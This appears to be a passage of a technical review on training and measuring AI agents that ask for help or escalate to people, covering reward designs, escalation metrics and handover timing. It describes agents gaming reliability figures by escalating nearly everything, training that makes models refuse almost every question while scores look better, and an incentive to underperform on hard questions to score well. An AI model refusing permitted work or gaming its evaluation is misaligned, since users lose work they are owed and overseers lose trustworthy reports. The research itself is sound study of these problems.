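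Expected cost depends on who sets the costs and who looks for the mistakes. If a vendor claims that a missed case costs no more than a review, agent B ranks ahead of agent A, with a cost of 104 against 110. Even at the correct cost of 10 per missed case, B still ranks ahead if the vendor counts only the missed cases that customers report and customers report fewer than about 11% of them.

An agent's risk at a chosen level of coverage falls when it escalates more. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) notes that a system can trivially raise its accuracy on the cases it keeps by escalating most cases. In the clinical test by Chatrath and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the reliability target only by sending every case to a person, so it did none of the work alone. A report of a system's reliability therefore also has to state its coverage.

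Refinement gain, a metric from collaborative effort scaling, rewards poor first drafts. In the travel-planning test, the basic version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest refinement gain of any agent (0.054) because its first drafts were so bad, even though its final plans were also the worst.

Even tests with human labels can reward the wrong behavior. Pochampally wrote a simple rule for when to ask for permission or information, based only on whether certain words appear, and when to act. The rule's decisions matched the annotators' labels in 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%) of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action, while the models' decisions changed in 46–71% of them. Pochampally had already seen the scenarios and wrote the rule to demonstrate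 this weakness, but an agent trained on similar tests could learn the same shortcut.

A developer can also make an agent look better by choosing the test format. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it had to carry out the same tasks with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but an agent's answers about when it would ask are poor evidence of how it behaves when carrying out a task.

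### A minimal set of figures

Pochampally recommends that test designers report five results separately: agreement with people, split into the two kinds of error; responses to matched pairs; variation between question formats; behavior with real tools; and whether the final action was the intended one. A company monitoring a deployed agent usually can't run matched pairs on its customers, but it could report four figures together, which the table gives for agents A and B.

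| Figure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 tasks | 100 | 40 |
| Missed cases, as a share of tasks that needed a person | 10% | 64% |
| Needless escalations, as a share of tasks that needed nobody | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 2, 10 or 50 | 120, 200 or 600 | 168, 680 or 3,240 |

The intervention rate should count the agent's own stops separately from interruptions by people, because a rise in interruptions may be the first sign that the agent is escalating too little. The share of missed cases has to come from a random audit, and the company should state how many cases it audited and the confidence interval. It should also report needless escalations, because an agent can miss few cases by asking about everything. Showing the combined error score at several weightings of missed cases against needless escalations lets readers apply their own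 view of how bad each mistake is. The company should still list the most serious missed cases individually, because an average can hide a single disaster.

These figures apply only to the workload measured. A business can improve all four by sending the agent only simple tasks, as it can with Fin's resolution rate, so it should also report what share of its work the agent receives. If the audit is too small to distinguish 10 missed cases from 64, the business should say so instead of publishing a recall figure.

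## Training and prompting agents to ask at the right time

A developer who can measure how often an agent skips a necessary question or asks a needless one can also train it to make both mistakes less often. The training reward then has to include a penalty for each question, and a badly chosen penalty can make the agent ask too often or too rarely.

### What a reward must balance

Suppose training gives an agent v points for a right answer and subtracts w points for a wrong one and c points for a question. The agent is right with probability p if it guesses and with probability a if it asks first. Asking earns more on average when

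(a − p)(v + w) > c, which rearranges to p < a − c/(v + w).

Let a be 0.95 and v be 1. If the penalty for a question, c, is 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong answer, w, is 0, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 85% sure. If w is 4, it should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure. It should never ask once c reaches a(v + w), which is 0.95 when w is 0 and 4.75 when w is 4. A question penalty that is reasonable under one reward function can therefore stop the agent from ever asking under another.

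Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already shows sometimes. A model that never asks questions will never receive a reward for a good one, however large the reward is. Researchers therefore often directly reward asking, instead of rewarding only the better answers that it leads to.

### HiL-Bench's training reward

Trinh and colleagues wanted to train a model to raise its Ask-F1, but that score is available only at the end of a task and doesn't show which questions helped. They replaced it with a two-part reward. The agent gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or concerns a blocker it has already resolved. At the end of the task, it also receives the fraction of the task's blockers that it found.

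The agent in the earlier example, which faces five blockers and resolves four of them with ten questions, earns 4 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.4 points. Rephrasing one of its useful questions ten more times would raise its Ask-F1 but lower this reward to 0.4. An agent that needed 50 questions to resolve the same four blockers would get −2.6, less than the zero it would get for asking no questions.

The final score is zero if the agent finds no blockers. Trinh and colleagues describe this condition as a safeguard against agents that avoid asking, but the share of blockers found would be zero in that case anyway. An agent that stays silent misses the points it could have earned but receives no further penalty.

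The reward favors asking even when a question will probably be useless. In a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. If the chance of uncovering a new blocker is u, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55u > 0.1(1 − u), or when u is above about 15%. For the agent to ask only when that chance is above 50%, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a useless question from 0.1 to 0.55.

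The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task. This makes sense in HiL-Bench, where an agent can't solve a task without resolving every blocker. In ordinary work, where many gaps don't matter, the same reward could teach an agent to ask about details the user would happily leave to it.

Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, with separate training for databases and software. In both areas, the trained model resolved more blockers and solved more tasks, and a larger share of its questions were useful. Training in either area alone also improved the model's questions in the other, though by less. The researchers show the gains in a chart without stating the figures. With 30 test tasks, each task changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence of improvement.

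The paper presents the transfer as evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But the model may have learned only to expect gaps and use the question tool, a habit that would transfer just as well because every task in both areas contained several blockers and used the same tool. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help separate the two explanations. Comparing it with a model trained only to solve the tasks would show how much the reward for questions contributed.

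### Rewarding information and penalizing repetition

HiL-Bench's reward requires a list of every gap in a task. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk that instead estimates a question's value from the reply. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the right answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

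gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

The agent receives a reward of 0.3 times the increase in the log probability of the right answer. If the user's reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the log probability increases by log 3, or about 1.1, and the agent receives 0.33. The agent receives almost nothing for a vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" if the user just repeats the request.

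This reward can improve the questions an agent asks, but it gives the agent no incentive to start asking. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty based on a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing for not asking. A third part of the reward measures how well the final answer matches the correct one.

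Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They also trained versions without one or both of the new rewards. The answer score in the table measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both new rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
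| Information reward only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determined how often the model asked, and the information reward made its questions more useful. Without the bonus, the share of its questions that failed also roughly doubled, for example because the model answered its own question before the user could reply.

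Prompting alone did much worse. When a prompt let the untrained model choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in response to 32.9% of the ambiguous requests and 41.0% of the clear ones. Supervised training on example conversations improved the model's answers, but it then never asked questions.

CIGAsk still produces many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, and at that share, roughly 60% of the requests the trained model asked about were clear. After the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of the requests it asked about would be clear. A reward tuned on one model may therefore not produce the same balance in another.

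AgentAsk, which Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built for teams of AI agents, uses stricter rules for rewarding questions. A small model checks each message that one agent passes to the next and decides whether to ask for clarification. It gains a point if its question settles the matter and loses a point if more clarification is needed. It also receives a penalty that grows with the number of recent questions after the first, and it shares in the reward if the team completes the task.

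Lin and colleagues removed parts of this reward in turn and tested the system on short programming problems. The table gives running times as percentages of the time the same team of agents took without AgentAsk.

| Reward | Problems solved | Running time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.55% | 103 | 7.7 |
| No penalty for frequent questions | 81.34% | 118 | 9.6 |
| No reward for settling the matter | 80.05% | 108 | 7.0 |
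| Final result only | 79.66% | 123 | 13.2 |

The team solved 79.04% of the problems without any clarification, so a reward based only on the final result barely improved accuracy while adding the most time and cost. Removing the penalty for frequent questions made the system slower and slightly less accurate. The accuracy differences are only a few points, and accuracy varied by about one point across repeated runs of the full system.

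If a task had four unrelated gaps, CIGAsk would reward each question that brought the agent closer to the right answer. AgentAsk would start penalizing questions after the first if they came close together, even if all four were necessary. This penalty suits quick checks between two agents better than large tasks with many unknowns. AgentAsk's questions go to other agents, so its results don't measure the burden on people.

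An agent can also ask people less by learning to find information itself. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order but doesn't remember the order number or email address. A prompted agent asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. After training, the same model looked up the account by the customer's name and ZIP code, found the order there and completed the change.

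Levy and colleagues trained this model to prefer questions that led to more of the evidence a task required, without penalizing it for each question. On one set of research tasks, where its questions were searches, it found 91.2% of the necessary evidence with 4.2 questions per task, compared with 81.6% and 5.9 before training. It also more than doubled the success rate in simulated retail service without further training. They found that training improved the model's choice of questions more readily than its judgment of when to stop asking.

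### Raising the price of a question

None of these experiments gives the agent a fixed penalty for each question and raises it in steps until the agent stops asking. Li and colleagues come closest by varying the size of CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus. The model asked questions on 68.1% of ambiguous requests with a bonus of 0.1, 87.3% with 0.3, and 78.9% with 0.5. But the bonus changes both the reward for necessary questions and the penalty for needless ones, so it doesn't work as a fixed penalty for asking. They also trained only one model at each setting, so the drop at 0.5 may be due to chance.

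DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a cleaner test, though it measured escalation rather than clarifying questions. They told models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the choice that the threshold requires, given the accuracy stated in the case.

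| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but led it to escalate less, so it acted in too many doubtful cases. Either change helped GPT-5-mini, possibly because even its lowest setting includes some reasoning. A developer can make both changes without retraining a model, but GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight.

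The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. Each calculation multiplied the chance of error, based on the accuracy stated in the case, by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 8, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which exceeds 1, so the model should escalate. The training covered six cost ratios from 2 to 50, which correspond to accuracy thresholds from 50% to 98%.

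The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 100% of cases at every ratio except the one where the two costs were equal, where it made a single error. It did equally well on film preferences, which were left out of its training. When the cost of an error changed, the model changed its decisions at the right point.

This success depended on the stated accuracy, because fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. When no accuracy was stated, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. It still chose correctly in about 84% of cases. The made-up figure did little harm at extreme ratios. If an error is 50 times as bad as an escalation, for instance, the model should escalate whether its accuracy is 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

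### How penalizing errors can end learning

Some researchers now train models with scoring rules like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. It should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% if λ is 4.5.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to abstain can produce one that refuses nearly everything. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering half of its questions correctly and a 20% chance on the other half. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5 points and a refusal scores 0, then answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Answering everything therefore loses about 1.5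 points per question, while answering only the easy questions earns about 0.23. The model can greatly improve its score by answering fewer questions of both kinds, but it may then be unable to learn to answer the easy ones again.

The reason lies in how training adjusts the choice between answering and abstaining. Let v now stand for the model's internal leaning toward answering, and σ(v) for the resulting probability that it answers. For a question that the model gets right with probability q, each update changes v in proportion to

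σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [m − β(v − v₀)], where m = (1 + λ)q − λ.

The term m is the expected score for answering, and β(v − v₀) is an anchor that developers add to pull a model back toward its original behavior, v₀, when training moves it too far. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. When the model almost never answers, the factor is nearly zero, so the reward for answering easy questions and the pull of the anchor both almost disappear.

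Che and colleagues call the result a collapse law because the average training score rises toward zero predictably, with its distance from zero shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t units of training. A developer watching the score would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering.

In the class of models that the proof covers, the collapse happens only if three conditions all hold. Answering everything must lose points on average. Abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. The model must also use a shared internal signal to judge different questions, so that learning to refuse hard questions makes it refuse easy ones too.

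The researchers reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a set of training questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 500 other questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept its knowledge even though it had stopped answering. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 100%.

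A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before it began answering many of the questions again. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but a developer might easily end training before the model recovers.

A common training method can also weaken the penalty for wrong answers. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If only one attempt gives an answer and the rest abstain, a wrong answer gets the same adjusted score whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. The effective penalty becomes 1, so the confidence needed to answer falls from 82% to 50%. On questions where its confidence is between those two levels, the model learns to give answers that the developer's rule was supposed to discourage.

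The repair is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, r, and it is scored on both:

reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − r)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is highest on average when r equals the true chance of being right. After training, separate software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

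The weight α on the reward for right answers has to be greater than 1. Without that reward, a model that correctly reports a 30% chance of success averages 0.79 points, and one that correctly reports a 10% chance averages 0.91. A model could then raise its score by getting worse at hard questions and lowering its reported confidence to match. With α at 2, the averages become 1.39 and 1.11, so the model that is right more often scores higher.

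With this training, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run, the larger model reached 94% accuracy, and its confidence passed the threshold on 98% of questions. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they didn't test whether it can report the same confidence in words.

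The evidence comes from short factual questions and one family of models. Che and colleagues note that two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of 1, and their training questions may not have met the condition that answering every question loses points.

Asking a person doesn't end the attempt as abstaining does, but the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) shrinks just as much when a model almost always acts alone. If the penalty for interventions makes asking lose points on average, training could push an agent to stop asking before it learns which questions are worthwhile. This is a conjecture that Che and colleagues didn't test. Their fix would avoid the risk because a developer could train the agent's confidence first and apply the penalty for asking afterwards. The developer could then change the penalty without retraining the agent.

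### Choosing the moment in a long task

In a long task, an agent also has to choose when to ask. If it waits, it may find the answer itself, but it may also waste work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies this choice for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one. As the small model works, a separate calculation updates an estimate of the probability that it will succeed, using signals such as the small model's uncertainty about the next word.

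Let each further step cost κ, a handover γ and a wrong answer L, and let the larger model be right with probability q. If the only alternative is to finish the task alone, the small model should hand over with s steps left when

B < q − γ/L + sκ/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, a task has 40 steps, L is 1, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and κ is 0.002. The threshold falls from 0.83 after the first step to 0.75 at the end. Since the small model starts with a 60% chance of success, this rule hands over 62% of tasks at the first step.

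That is too early, because the model could continue for one more step at little cost and learn more about its chances. Shaikh works backward from the last step to include the value of this information. The resulting threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end of the task, when it jumps to 0.75. Before then, the model hands over only when failure is nearly certain. In the table, running cost includes the small model's steps and any handovers, but not the harm from errors.

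| Rule | Tasks correct | Tasks handed over | Running cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 |
| Compare with finishing alone | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Include the value of waiting | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

The last rule beats the larger model partly because the simulation unrealistically assumes that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks. The best time to hand over also depends heavily on prices. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the best rule was to hand over almost immediately.

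Shaikh then made some failing tasks look like successes, so that the small model was wrong with high confidence. Disguising 30% of the failing tasks lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the share of tasks handed over from 47% to 37%.

A test with real models used 257 short programming tasks and a simpler rule with one fixed threshold. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With handovers during the work, the pair solved 74.7% and generated about as much text as the small model alone. Handing over only after the small model had finished took about 40% more text for nearly the same accuracy. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. A person would take much longer than a model to pick up half-finished work, which would raise γ and favor fewer handovers.

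Zhou and colleagues built a scheduler that decides when a person should check an agent's work. They assume that an error spoils every later step, and that a person who finds a wrong result will go back to the last approved step and inspect each step from there. For every possible checkpoint, the scheduler adds the time for the check to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work. It then works backward from the end to find the fastest schedule.

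Suppose a task has two steps, and checking progress, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, checking once at the end takes 1.9 minutes on average, including corrections but not the time spent explaining them, and checking after each step takes 2.7. If the chance is 50%, checking once takes 8.5 minutes and checking after each step takes 8. The extra check therefore saves time only if the agent is unreliable.

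This scheduler uses an estimate of the agent's reliability at each kind of step, whereas Shaikh's method responds to signs of trouble in the current attempt. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating these estimates as the agent succeeds or fails, which would make the two approaches more similar.

A developer could also try to predict when users want to step in. Such predictions could spare people unwelcome interruptions, but people don't always want to step in when they should. In three trials of Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants saw an unexpected result in a cooking game but overlooked the original error because they expected the agent to correct itself later. An agent that asked only when its user was likely to intervene would repeat such oversights. These predictions are therefore better for choosing a convenient moment to ask than for deciding whether a question is necessary.

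### How far simulated users limit the results

Most of these experiments replaced the person with software, which always replies immediately and never loses patience. HiL-Bench's ask_human tool returns a stored answer, AgentAsk consults other agents, and Shaikh's small model hands over to a larger one. In CIGAsk's training, GPT-4o played a user who knew exactly what the request meant, replied in under 20 words and refused to answer vague questions.

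Li and colleagues tested how much the quality of the replies matters by training CIGAsk with weaker simulated users.

| Simulated user | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46.2% |

In a check of eight conversations, the 7B model's replies matched the user's intention every time, but the 3B model's did so only once. When the agent asked which expense the user meant, for example, the 3B model named the wrong one. An agent trained with the 3B model's replies asked about barely half as many ambiguous requests as one trained with GPT-4o. Real users also give wrong or careless answers, so training an agent on their replies might teach it to stop asking, even if it is never penalized for asking.

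Experiments with simulated users are enough to show that training can change when an agent asks, and that better questions can improve its work. But they don't measure how many questions a person would tolerate, because the researchers chose the penalties for questions themselves. For example, the 0.1 points that HiL-Bench subtracts for a useless question don't correspond to any measured amount of time or annoyance.

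The study by Zhou and colleagues is the main exception, since it timed real people. But its agents had fixed speeds and planned errors, and its participants did not have to supervise them alongside their own work. An office worker who receives a question during a meeting may answer an hour later or not at all. A developer could use logs from a working product to estimate how much such delays slow the work, but would also have to count the questions that users ignored. Otherwise the estimate would come only from people who had time to reply, and would understate how much questions delay the work.
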